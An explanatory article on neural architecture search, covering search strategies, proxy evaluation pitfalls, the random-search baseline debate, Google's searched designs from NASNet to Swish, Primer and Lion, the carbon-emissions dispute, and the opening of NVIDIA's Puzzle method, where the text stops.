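# Automated model search and neural architecture search in the building of new AI models

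## How a machine can search for a model design

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose the design of a neural network, a job that engineers otherwise do by experience and trial and error. It is a branch of automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software chooses models, settings or data processing. The idea dates from the late 1980s, but it drew wide attention only in 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran 800 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) for two weeks and found networks that could compete with hand-made ones. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Architecture Search* that the field produced over a thousand papers in two years. Since 2025, companies have also given the work to language-model agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to edit code, launch training jobs, read the results and decide the next step.

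### What an engineer decides

A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by a procedure called gradient descent. The computer measures the network's error on example data (the loss), adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Training adjusts a network's weights, but someone still has to choose the architecture, meaning which layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. They also have to set the hyperparameters, which training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples each step uses). Finally, they have to select and mix the training data and write the code, including the routines that carry out the arithmetic on the chip.

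SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters from the company Hugging Face, shows how people make such choices. Its developers wanted a model that could run on a user's own device. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), that goal ruled out a mixture of experts, because such models need a lot of memory. A mixture of experts is a layer made of many small sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token (a word or piece of a word). The team also had to choose a type of attention, the kind of layer in which each token draws on other tokens. An attention layer stores data about the text so far in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting parts of the layer share stored data. To find out whether quality would suffer, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Hugging Face's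 *SmolLM3* reports that the new layer matched the old one, and the team adopted it.

The final training run used 11 trillion tokens, so the test was under one percent the size of the run it was meant to inform. But such tests add up. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), puts experiments and debugging at over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half the final run's total. This process is already a search in which people choose what to try next.

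### Search space, strategy and evaluation

An automated search has three parts. The search space is the set of candidate designs the algorithm may consider. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next one to try. Evaluation is the method for scoring a candidate, ideally without training it in full.

In symbols, let A be the search space, a one architecture in it, and w the network's weights. Write T(w, a) for the loss on the training data and V(w, a) for the loss on separate validation data, which the network has not trained on. The task is then:

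find the a in A that minimises V(ŵ(a), a), where ŵ(a) is the w that minimises T(w, a).

Architecture search nests one minimisation inside another. The outer one searches for the best architecture, and the inner one trains each candidate. Evaluating an architecture therefore requires a complete training run, and most of the field's inventions are ways to avoid or shorten these runs.

A simple search space is a chain with a fixed number of layers and a short list of options for each layer. If a network has 20 layers and each can be one of 5 types, there are 5²⁰ candidates, or about 95 trillion. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gives 4 GPU-hours as the time needed to fully train one small network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Fully training every candidate would therefore take about 44 billion GPU-years.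 Even with the fastest evaluation considered in the paper, 0.8 minutes per candidate, it would take about 145 million. A search can therefore evaluate only a sample of the space, and faster evaluation allows a larger sample. In 1,000 GPU-hours, a search can evaluate 250 candidates at 4 GPU-hours each or 75,000 at 0.8 minutes each.

Engineers can also make the search space smaller. In a cell-based space, an approach that Google's NASNet made popular, the algorithm designs only one or two small blocks, called cells, and people stack copies of them into a full network. A cell found on small images can then go into a deeper network for large ones. Building more human decisions into the space makes it easier to find a good network but harder to find one that nobody would have thought of.

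Accuracy is rarely the only goal. Klein notes in *Automating Neural Network Design* that the cost of running a model recurs with every query and in time exceeds the cost of training it. A search can therefore return a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without losing on another. If three networks reach 92% accuracy in 40 milliseconds, 90% in 20, and 89% in 30, the first two belong on the front. The third does not, because the second is both faster and more accurate. If the time limit is fixed, the search can instead include it in the score, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the score of any network that is too slow.

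### From random search to supernets

Random search, the simplest strategy, draws architectures at random, scores each one, and keeps the best. With k draws, the best one should rank in about the top 100/k percent of the space, however large the space is. In the 20-layer example, 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one architecture in the top one percent. Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse architectures in the top one percent are than the single best one.

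Early stopping lets a search test more networks with the same amount of compute. Suppose 256 random networks each train for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The best quarter continue to 4 epochs, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on until one network reaches 256 epochs. This takes 1,024 epochs in total, compared with 65,536 if every network trained for 256.

The other strategies use past scores to choose the next candidate. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a reward. A second network, the controller, outputs an architecture one decision at a time. The computer trains that architecture and measures its validation accuracy, which is the reward. An update then makes the decisions in high-scoring architectures more probable. In the 20-layer example, the controller might begin by giving each type of layer a probability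 of one fifth. After many rounds, it would give most of the probability at each position to one or two types.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained networks. At each step, the algorithm draws a few at random, picks the most accurate as a parent, copies it with one change (such as a different type of layer 7), trains the copy and adds it to the population. Regularized evolution, a successful variant, then removes the oldest network even if it is the best, so a network that scored well through one lucky training run cannot remain a parent indefinitely. In a direct comparison by its inventors, this variant beat both random search and reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimisation, another common choice, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick candidates whose predicted scores are high or uncertain.

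All these methods may train thousands of networks separately. A supernet avoids this by combining every candidate into one large network, so that candidates share weights. In the 20-layer example, the supernet holds 5 versions of each layer, 100 in all, and any path that takes one version per layer is one of the 95 trillion candidates. Adding a sixth version of each layer raises the total from 100 to 120 but multiplies the number of candidates by almost 40.

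Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, combined a supernet with a controller. Their method, ENAS, alternates between two steps:

1. The controller picks a path through the supernet, and a batch of training data updates the weights on that path.
2. The controller picks several paths, the computer scores them on validation data with the shared weights as they stand, and the scores update the controller.

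No candidate is trained from scratch until the search is over. Pham and colleagues estimated that their method needs a thousandth of the computation of standard NAS. Their best network misclassified 2.89% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 2.65% for NASNet, which required far more computation.

Differentiable search goes further and removes the controller. Gradient descent can adjust only quantities that vary smoothly, and a choice among five layer types does not. *DARTS* (2018) replaces the choice with a mixture. Every layer runs all five operations o₁ to o₅ on its input x and adds up the results:

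output = p₁·o₁(x) + p₂·o₂(x) + … + p₅·o₅(x), where pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / (exp(α₁) + … + exp(α₅)).

The shares p always sum to one, and the numbers α that determine them can be adjusted. If all five α are equal, each operation has a share of 0.2. The algorithm then alternates between a gradient step that adjusts the α to lower the validation loss and one that adjusts the weights w to lower the training loss. Strictly, the weights should be fully trained for the current mixture before each step on α, but DARTS approximates the fully trained weights with a single training step. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest share in each position, deletes the others and trains the remaining network from scratch.

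The last step is a weak point because an operation can have a large share in the mixture without being the best one alone. White and colleagues describe a bias in such methods towards skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. These connections may help the supernet to train, and so gain more weight than their usefulness in the final network justifies. Running every option at once also takes several times the memory of a normal network.

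### Agents that write the design

The methods described so far all choose from options that people wrote. A language-model agent can write the code for a new design, so it is not limited to a fixed list. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), for example, the agent could switch from attention to a state-space layer, which carries a running summary of the sequence. A NAS controller cannot naturally express this kind of change. However, the agent's code may fail to run, and because the agent can change the training settings together with the architecture, it is harder to tell which of the two produced an improvement. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), older optimisers still beat agents when the search was limited to a fixed set of numerical settings.

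*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model both to write designs and to write the menu of options for a search. In the paper's system, AgentNAS, the model proposes up to eight architectures at a time, with training settings for each, and other agents turn the proposals into code. Each network trains for 30% of its planned training run. After at most 160 evaluations, the best design becomes a scaffold with up to 20 slots, and the language model writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. An evolutionary algorithm then searches the combinations.

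The system beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks. To isolate the effect of architecture, Jeong and colleagues also froze the language model's first design and let it tune only the training settings for 160 evaluations. Searching over architectures as well gave a much better result on five of six tasks. The language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled. Switching to evolutionary search after that point sometimes helped, and over ten repeated runs the gain was statistically significant on three of the six tasks. These were small networks, each trained on a single GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory, so the relative contributions of the two search methods may differ when the networks being designed are large language models.

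### How a cheap test can mislead

A proxy is a cheap measurement that stands in for the result people care about. It may be a short training run, a smaller model, a fraction of the data or a score from a supernet. Its absolute value can be far off without doing harm, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. Four invented networks show what happens when it does not:

| Candidate | Accuracy after a short run | Proxy rank | Accuracy after full training | True rank |
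|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0% | 1 | 90.5% | 4 |
| B | 69.5% | 2 | 92.0% | 2 |
| C | 68.0% | 3 | 93.5% | 1 |
| D | 64.0% | 4 | 91.0% | 3 |

Network A learns fast and levels off early, while C starts slowly and keeps improving. A search that ranks networks only by the proxy returns A, the worst of the four. If it keeps the top two and trains both to the end, it returns B and misses C, which is better. Trying thousands more candidates would not fix this, since a larger sample also contains more networks that learn fast and level off early.

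Li and Talwalkar trained four networks that DARTS had found on CIFAR-10 and saw their ranking by test error change between 100 and 600 epochs. The network with the lowest error after 100 epochs, 7.51%, had the highest after 600, 3.05%. The best network after 600 epochs, with an error of 2.77%, had ranked third at 100.

Some of that reshuffling may be chance. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS space twice, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, which means that roughly a quarter of all pairs swapped places, so even full training is a noisy way to rank candidates this close together. When they kept the seed and changed the depth of the networks, the correlation was 0.54. Searching on a shallow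 network and then building a deep one is a common shortcut, and on this evidence it changed the ranking about as much as retraining the same networks with a new seed.

Supernets add another source of error because their shared weights are a compromise among all the candidates that use them. Studies differ on how well supernet rankings match those from separate training. White and colleagues conclude that the match depends on the search space, the training method and the data, and is hard to predict. The usual safeguard is to train a few finalists in full before choosing one.

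### The random-search objection

Early NAS papers compared their methods with very weak versions of random search. The ENAS paper used a single random architecture for comparison, and the DARTS paper used between 8 and 24. In 2019 Li and Talwalkar ran random search with early stopping for about as much computing time as DARTS, enough to try over 300 architectures on one test and over 700 on another. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting the next word, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS. On CIFAR-10 its best network had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS.

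The CIFAR-10 figure slightly overstates how well random search did, since it is the best of ten training runs that averaged 3.03%. DARTS still did better, with an average of 2.78%. A third method, random search with a supernet, came close to DARTS on images. On text it beat DARTS with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7, although a repeat with new seeds reached only 56.5. The elaborate search strategies had contributed much less than their inventors supposed.

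Yang and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing search methods with random sampling, an even weaker baseline than random search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which keeps the best of many draws, from random sampling, which takes only one. A method that cannot beat random sampling has gained nothing from searching. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods on five image datasets, and in 13 of the 40 pairings the searched networks were on average worse than randomly sampled ones. They then fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, so any search strategy had little room to improve on a random choice. The training recipe had a larger effect, with accuracy rising by over three percentage points from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate.

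These were small datasets and narrow search spaces, and a group mostly at Google objected that real projects look different. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran their supernet method, TuNAS, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, in three search spaces of increasing size. They compared the networks it found only with random networks of about the same speed.

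| Candidates in the space | TuNAS | Best of 250 random networks | Earlier published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| about 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| about 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

TuNAS's lead over random search grew from 0.7 to 1.7 points as the space widened, even though the comparison favoured random search, since one run of TuNAS took about as much compute as 15 to 30 random networks. The last column shows that the search matched existing designs but barely improved on them. In the larger spaces, however, it did so without the hand-tuned layer widths that earlier searches had relied on.

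The dispute has since settled. As White and colleagues summarize the evidence, random search does well where experts have filled the space with good candidates, and badly in large and varied spaces. It remains the standard baseline, and the objection has returned for systems in which language models write the candidates. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that simple baselines matched or beat elaborate pipelines that evolve programs in every field they tried. Jeong and colleagues found that evolution and random search each won on three of six tasks in AgentNAS when both used the slots the language model had written. Changing the space made far more difference. On one image task, random search reached an error of 11.3% after 160 evaluations in those slots, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 evaluations in an older, general-purpose space.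 Even with the up to 160 evaluations the language model had spent on the design behind the slots, the total was less than a third of the 1,000 used in the older space.

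## Google's searched designs, from NASNet to Lion

Google was the first company to make NAS a routine part of building models. Between 2016 and 2018, its researchers showed that a search using thousands of GPU-days could match, and then beat, the best hand-made image classifiers. They then searched for networks suited to phones and datacentres, and for single formulas that engineers could put into any model. Other companies now use some of those formulas in their language models.

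### The first image classifiers

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. For every layer, their controller chose the filters' height, width and number, and which earlier layers supply the input. Each candidate trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 800 candidates training at a time. The reward was the cube of the validation accuracy, which widens the gaps between good networks. At 95% accuracy, for example, a lead of one point becomes a lead of nearly three.

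After testing 12,800 candidates, the researchers tuned the best one's learning rate and a few other settings with a small grid search, then trained it fully. It misclassified 3.65% of the test images. DenseNet, a hand-made network with a similar design, had reached 3.74%, but another version of DenseNet was already at 3.46%. The method did better on Penn Treebank, where it produced a cell for a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. The network reached a perplexity of 62.4, beating the previous best by 3.6.

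White and colleagues say this search took two weeks, which is probably an underestimate. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), which Zoph and Le also co-wrote, gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

The 2017 paper introduced NASNet and its search space, which is based on two types of cell. One keeps the height and width of its input, and the other halves them. For each cell, the controller made 25 choices about which earlier outputs to use, which operations to apply to them and how to combine the results. Researchers fixed everything around the cells, including their order, the number of copies and the rule that the number of filters doubles whenever the resolution halves. They also chose the 13 available operations from those common in published networks.

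The researchers ran the search on CIFAR-10, then built a larger network from the winning cells. It classified 82.7% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand-made network, with 28% less computation. Random search over the same space of cells did only slightly worse than the controller, which Zoph and colleagues took as a sign that they had constructed the space well. Two years later, the strong performance of random search became a general objection to architecture search.

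In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with regularized evolution, using a population of 100 networks and sampling 25 at each step. In five repeated runs of each method, evolution found good networks sooner than reinforcement learning. By the end, both methods had produced about equally accurate networks, but the evolved ones needed less computation to run. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet after the researchers enlarged it to fill the available memory.

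| Search | Candidates | Hardware and time | Chip-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 | 3.65% error, CIFAR-10 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 | 82.7% accuracy, ImageNet |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 GPUs, 7 days | 3,150 | 83.9% accuracy, ImageNet |

The NASNet search used faster GPUs than the other two, so the table overstates how much cheaper it was.

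### Putting the phone into the score

NASNet was accurate but slow. On a Google Pixel phone its small version took 183 milliseconds per image, compared with 113 for MobileNetV1, a hand-made Google network that needs about the same number of multiplications and additions. Counting arithmetic was evidently a poor proxy for speed. *MnasNet* (2018) describes a search that ran every candidate on real phones and put the measured time, or latency, into the reward:

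reward = accuracy × (latency / target)^w, with a target of 75 milliseconds and w = −0.07.

The researchers had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually brings a relative accuracy gain of about 5%. They chose w so that two networks on that trade-off would receive the same reward, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1 and gives w ≈ −0.07.

For example, MobileNetV2, a hand-made successor to MobileNetV1, has an accuracy of 72.0% and a latency of exactly 75 milliseconds, so its penalty factor is 1 and its reward is 0.720. NASNet-A has an accuracy of 74.0% and a latency of 183 milliseconds. Its penalty factor is (183/75)^−0.07 = 0.939, and its reward is 0.74 × 0.939 = 0.695. The less accurate network therefore gets the higher reward. Rewards during the search were lower than these because the accuracy in the formula came from only five epochs of training on ImageNet.

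A soft penalty on latency also lets one search return several good compromises between accuracy and speed. Two of the networks it found, MnasNet-A1 (75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds) and MnasNet-A3 (76.7% at 103 milliseconds), both have a reward of 0.750 when it is calculated from their final results. An engineer can choose between them according to how much time an application allows.

The search sampled about 8,000 networks in four and a half days on 64 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Its designers had already narrowed the search space greatly by using MobileNetV2 as the reference. For each of a few blocks, the controller chose the type of operation and could add or remove one layer and make the layers 25% wider or narrower. All layers within a block had to be identical, which cut a typical space from 10³⁹ candidates to 10¹³.

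MnasNet-A1 was 3.2 points more accurate than MobileNetV2 at nearly the same speed. Part of the gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a recent hand-designed module that strengthens some channels of the image data and weakens others. When the researchers removed it from the available options, the search still found a network with 74.5% accuracy at 77 milliseconds, so about 2.5 of the 3.2 points did not depend on it.

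### EfficientNet and the later MobileNets

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used the MnasNet space again but replaced latency in the reward with the amount of computation, because they had no particular device in mind. The search produced one small network, EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters and an accuracy of 77.1%. The seven larger members of the family, B1 to B7, came from a scaling rule that people devised:

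depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, image resolution × γ^φ, where α·β²·γ² ≈ 2.

Width and resolution appear squared because doubling either quadruples the computation, whereas doubling depth only doubles it. Each increase of φ by one therefore roughly doubles the computation. A small grid search on B0 gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. With φ = 2, the network becomes 44% deeper and 21% wider, and takes images with 32% more pixels along each side.

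Tan and Le chose this shortcut because repeating the search around a large model would have taken too much compute. EfficientNet-B7 matched the 84.3% accuracy of an enlarged AmoebaNet with 557 million parameters, and was 8.4 times smaller and 6.1 times faster. The rule also improved hand-made networks such as ResNet, so it did not depend on B0 having come from a search.

People intervened more directly in designing the next phone network. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), the large version starts from an unchanged MnasNet-A1. For the small version, the researchers ran a new search with w = −0.15, because accuracy changes more steeply with latency in very small networks. With this setting, a network that takes twice as long to run must be about 11% more accurate to earn the same reward.

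A second algorithm, NetAdapt, then trimmed both networks. At each step it generated several narrower versions, each at least 1% faster, trained them briefly and kept the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. It repeated this until the network met its latency target.

The researchers then made changes by hand that neither algorithm could make. They moved a computationally heavy layer at the end of the network to after the step that averages over the image, so that it processes one position instead of 49, which saved 7 milliseconds. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2. They also adopted a faster-to-compute version of Swish, a formula found by another Google search and described below. MobileNetV3-Large matched MnasNet-A1's accuracy of 75.2% and ran in 51 milliseconds instead of 71. Moving the layer and halving the filters account for almost half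 of the time saved.

For *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024), Google switched to the supernet method TuNAS. The researchers designed a block with two optional depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and so need little arithmetic. At every position, the search determines whether to include each convolution and whether its filters are 3×3 or 5×5. Including neither, either or both gives four kinds of block, three of which engineers had already invented.

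With all four kinds of block available, the search found a network with 83.3% accuracy. When limited to one existing kind, similar to a hand-made design called ConvNeXt, it found a network with 83.2% accuracy that needed 11% more arithmetic but ran equally fast on a Pixel 8. When limited to the standard MobileNet block, it reached 82.3%.

Because candidates in the supernet shared weights, TuNAS tended to choose small filters and narrow layers. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two steps, choosing the layer widths first and the optional parts second. The resulting network was 0.2 points more accurate and 5% faster than one found in a single step. They also designed a fast attention layer by hand, placed it in the last stages of some versions of MobileNetV4, and avoided components that run badly on particular chips. On phone processors and Google's Edge TPU, MobileNetV4 is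 about twice as fast as MobileNetV3 at the same accuracy.

Training methods affected accuracy more than any of these searches did. Distillation, which trains a network to reproduce a larger model's outputs, raised the biggest MobileNetV4 from 83.4% to 86.6%. Qin and colleagues also retrained the older networks with modern methods, which raised the hand-made MobileNetV1 from 70.6% to 74.0% but MobileNetV3 only from 75.2% to 75.5%. The gap between them shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5, although MobileNetV3 still uses well under half the arithmetic.

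### H2O-NAS in the datacentre

Google later extended the approach to models that run on its servers. *Hyperscale Hardware Optimized Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes H2O-NAS, a system that searches for image models and for recommendation models, which predict what a user will click or watch. It uses a supernet and can search spaces of up to 10²⁸⁰ candidates. Google built it to learn from production traffic, so a search can use the same data stream as the model it is improving.

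H2O-NAS uses a small neural network to predict each candidate's speed, because timing every candidate on a server chip would take too long. The network trains first on many simulated timings, then on fewer measurements from real hardware to correct the simulator's errors.

Li and colleagues report that the searched models ran 22% to 56% faster and were 17% to 25% more energy-efficient than their baselines, at the same or better quality. The baselines were already strong designs, and some came from earlier searches. Google produced these figures itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the search because it depends on Google's traffic.

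### Swish and the gated layers of language models

Engineers can move a single searched formula into new architectures, so it can last longer than a complete searched network, which suits one purpose and soon goes out of date. The most widespread example is an activation function, which a network applies to each number a layer produces before passing it on. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

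Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built candidates from a menu of simple functions such as x², sin(x) and max(x, 0), along with ways of combining two of them. They tried every formula in the small spaces and used a controller for the larger ones, which held about 10¹² formulas. To score a formula, they trained a 20-layer network with it on CIFAR-10. Complicated formulas consistently lost to simple ones. Of the eight best new formulas, six also worked in three larger networks, and the researchers picked one of those for further tests:

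Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The factor σ(βx) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a soft switch. With β = 1, Swish turns an input of 2 into 1.76 and an input of −1 into −0.27, while ReLU gives 2 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a small NASNet and by 0.6 in a large hand-designed network.

With β = 1, Swish is identical to the SiLU, which Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had designed by hand several months earlier in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The formula was also easy for the search to find, because the search's building blocks already included the combination σ(x₁)·x₂. The search added a comparison with many alternatives and evidence that the formula worked outside reinforcement learning.

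The evidence comparing Swish with GELU, a similar hand-made function, is mixed. Ramachandran and colleagues, who proposed Swish, found it better than GELU on eight of nine models and equal on the ninth. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), which introduced GELU, reports the opposite order, with SiLU (Swish with β = 1) behind GELU but usually ahead of ReLU.

Swish reached language models through another hand-made idea. Nearly all of them are Transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each token separately. In a standard feed-forward layer, the input x passes through a weight matrix W, an activation function and a second matrix W₂. Noam Shazeer of Google tried several replacements in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), including one called SwiGLU:

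standard: output = max(0, xW) · W₂

SwiGLU: output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) · W₂

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The added matrix V produces a second version of the input, and the Swish term controls how much of each entry passes through. This gating came from earlier work that used σ alone as the gate. Shazeer fixed β at 1, so the function in SwiGLU is the SiLU.

Shazeer offered no theory for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". The reasons remain poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). The layer still spread, and it is part of the design Meta used for its LLaMA models. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls that design the most widely used Transformer architecture in practice.

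### Primer and squared ReLU

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave its search much more freedom. The candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication, and each program defined the block that a Transformer repeats. The search would have had to assemble even attention from these operations. Of random programs as long as a Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore filled the first population with copies of the Transformer and let evolution modify them.

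The researchers scored each candidate by its perplexity after a fixed training budget of 24 TPU-hours. A change that slowed each training step could therefore still win if it reduced the number of steps needed by enough, as the two most useful changes did. To save compute, the search stopped the weaker half of the candidates at each of several checkpoints and used seven TPU-hours of training as a proxy for the full 24. It evaluated about 25,000 candidates at an average of 1.1 TPU-hours each, or roughly 27,500 TPU-hours in total. The researchers then retrained the best 100 to choose a winner.

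The winning program needed a lot of sorting by hand. One of its changes multiplied some values by −1.12 and made no difference. Another, in which parts of the attention layer shared weights, generally made results worse. A third worked only on texts of a fixed length. So and colleagues tested the changes one at a time in two codebases and recommended just two of them. One adds a small convolution inside attention, so that each token's data mixes with that of the tokens just before it. The other squares the output of ReLU:

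squared ReLU(x) = max(0, x)²

An input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 gives 0. The formula resembles a gated layer whose gate and gated values come from the same matrix, so it needs no third matrix. In the researchers' own tests, it outperformed SwiGLU.

At 500 million parameters, Primer matched T5, a standard Transformer, using 4.2 times less training compute. At 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the compute of a Transformer similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 XL. The search had used models of about 35 million parameters, so its main findings held at more than 50 times that size. One exception was the winning program's very wide feed-forward layer, which the researchers left out. It helped a great deal in small models but less in large ones.

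Most developers stayed with SwiGLU, but Seo and colleagues list squared ReLU in the feed-forward layers of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, which combine a few attention layers with many state-space layers. Primer is the likely source of the squared ReLU, because So and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing that such a function was useful in Transformers.

### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

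Google also searched for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) presents Lion, which keeps only the first and therefore needs less memory. If g is the current gradient, m the running average and w a weight, one step of Lion is:

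1. c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
2. w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)
3. m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets a slight pull of the weight towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction of c. If β₁ is 0.9, m is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2, then c = 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 and its sign is +1. Leaving aside the pull towards zero, the weight falls by η, the same amount as if c were 250.

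The search evolved short programs, starting from human-written optimizers. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that a single run evaluated about 30,000 functions. Programs that did well on small tasks often failed on large ones, so the researchers added a selection stage that tested the best programs on progressively larger tasks. They then simplified the winning program, which is why the final rule fits in three lines.

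Google uses Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. On language models, Lion performed as well as Adam or better, and its advantage grew with the batch size. In some settings, however, the improvement was small or not statistically significant. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) points out that Lion's sign function can prevent training from converging in some models, and a later variant replaces it with a smoother function.

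A separate evolutionary search later found sign-based steps too, and *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) treats this as independent support for them. The support is limited because that search tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps and kept parts of Adam alongside the sign.

### The dispute over carbon emissions

The best-known criticism of NAS concerned the Evolved Transformer, an earlier Google search for a better language architecture. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search had produced emissions equivalent to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. They had no access to Google's records and worked from the published description of the search. The car comparison became a standard example of AI's environmental impact.

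Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the actual figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues' estimate. They traced the difference to two assumptions in that estimate. The search ran on more efficient TPUs in one of Google's own datacentres, rather than on GPUs in an average American datacentre as Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which accounts for a factor of about five. It also used a small proxy model rather than full-sized candidates, which accounts for a factor of about 19.

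Patterson's group included the developers of the Evolved Transformer, who had the records but also an interest in a low figure. Still, the larger of the two errors concerns how the search worked rather than how much electricity Google uses, and the developers were best placed to know how it worked. The corrected figure covers only this search and does not show that the figures for earlier searches, which trained thousands of networks for weeks, were as low.

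Emissions also depend on how much people train the resulting design, because the search runs once but the design saves compute each time it is trained. Primer's search, for example, took 27,500 TPU-hours. If Primer always cut training compute by a factor of 4.2, it would save roughly that much once people had used it for training that would otherwise have taken about 36,000 TPU-hours.

### What current Google models inherit

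Google publishes the weights of its Gemma language models, so outsiders can see which of these parts they contain. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which studies how an attacker could reconstruct a layer's weights from its outputs, includes a Gemma configuration among its targets. The configuration's feed-forward layers have the gated form that Shazeer tested in 2020, but with GELU, a hand-designed function, as the gate. The Qwen3 models from Alibaba, a Chinese competitor, use SwiGLU, whose gate is Swish, the function that Google's search promoted.

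MobileNet-V5, the image encoder in Gemma 3n, is a more direct descendant of the phone networks. Google's developer guide to Gemma 3n (2025), a version of Gemma for phones and laptops, describes the encoder as ten times larger than the biggest MobileNetV4. It reuses MobileNetV4's fast attention layer and its block with optional parts. People designed both components, and the MobileNetV4 search only decided how to configure the blocks.

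## How NVIDIA's Puzzle cuts a trained language model to fit a chip

After a search, Google's engineers usually trained the chosen network from scratch. That costs too much for large language models, so NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, searches after training instead. Its method, Puzzle, takes a trained model, called the parent, and looks for versions of its layers that run faster on a particular chip while changing the model's output as little as possible. People design and train the parent, and the search only selects which parts to shrink or remove.

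Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Build several cheaper alternatives for every layer and train each one to imitate the original.
2. Measure how much time and memory each alternative needs on the target chip.
3. Swap each alternative into the parent on its own and measure how much the parent's output changes.
4. Choose one option per layer with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.
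5. Repair the assembled model by distillation, with the parent as the teacher.

### Building and scoring the pieces

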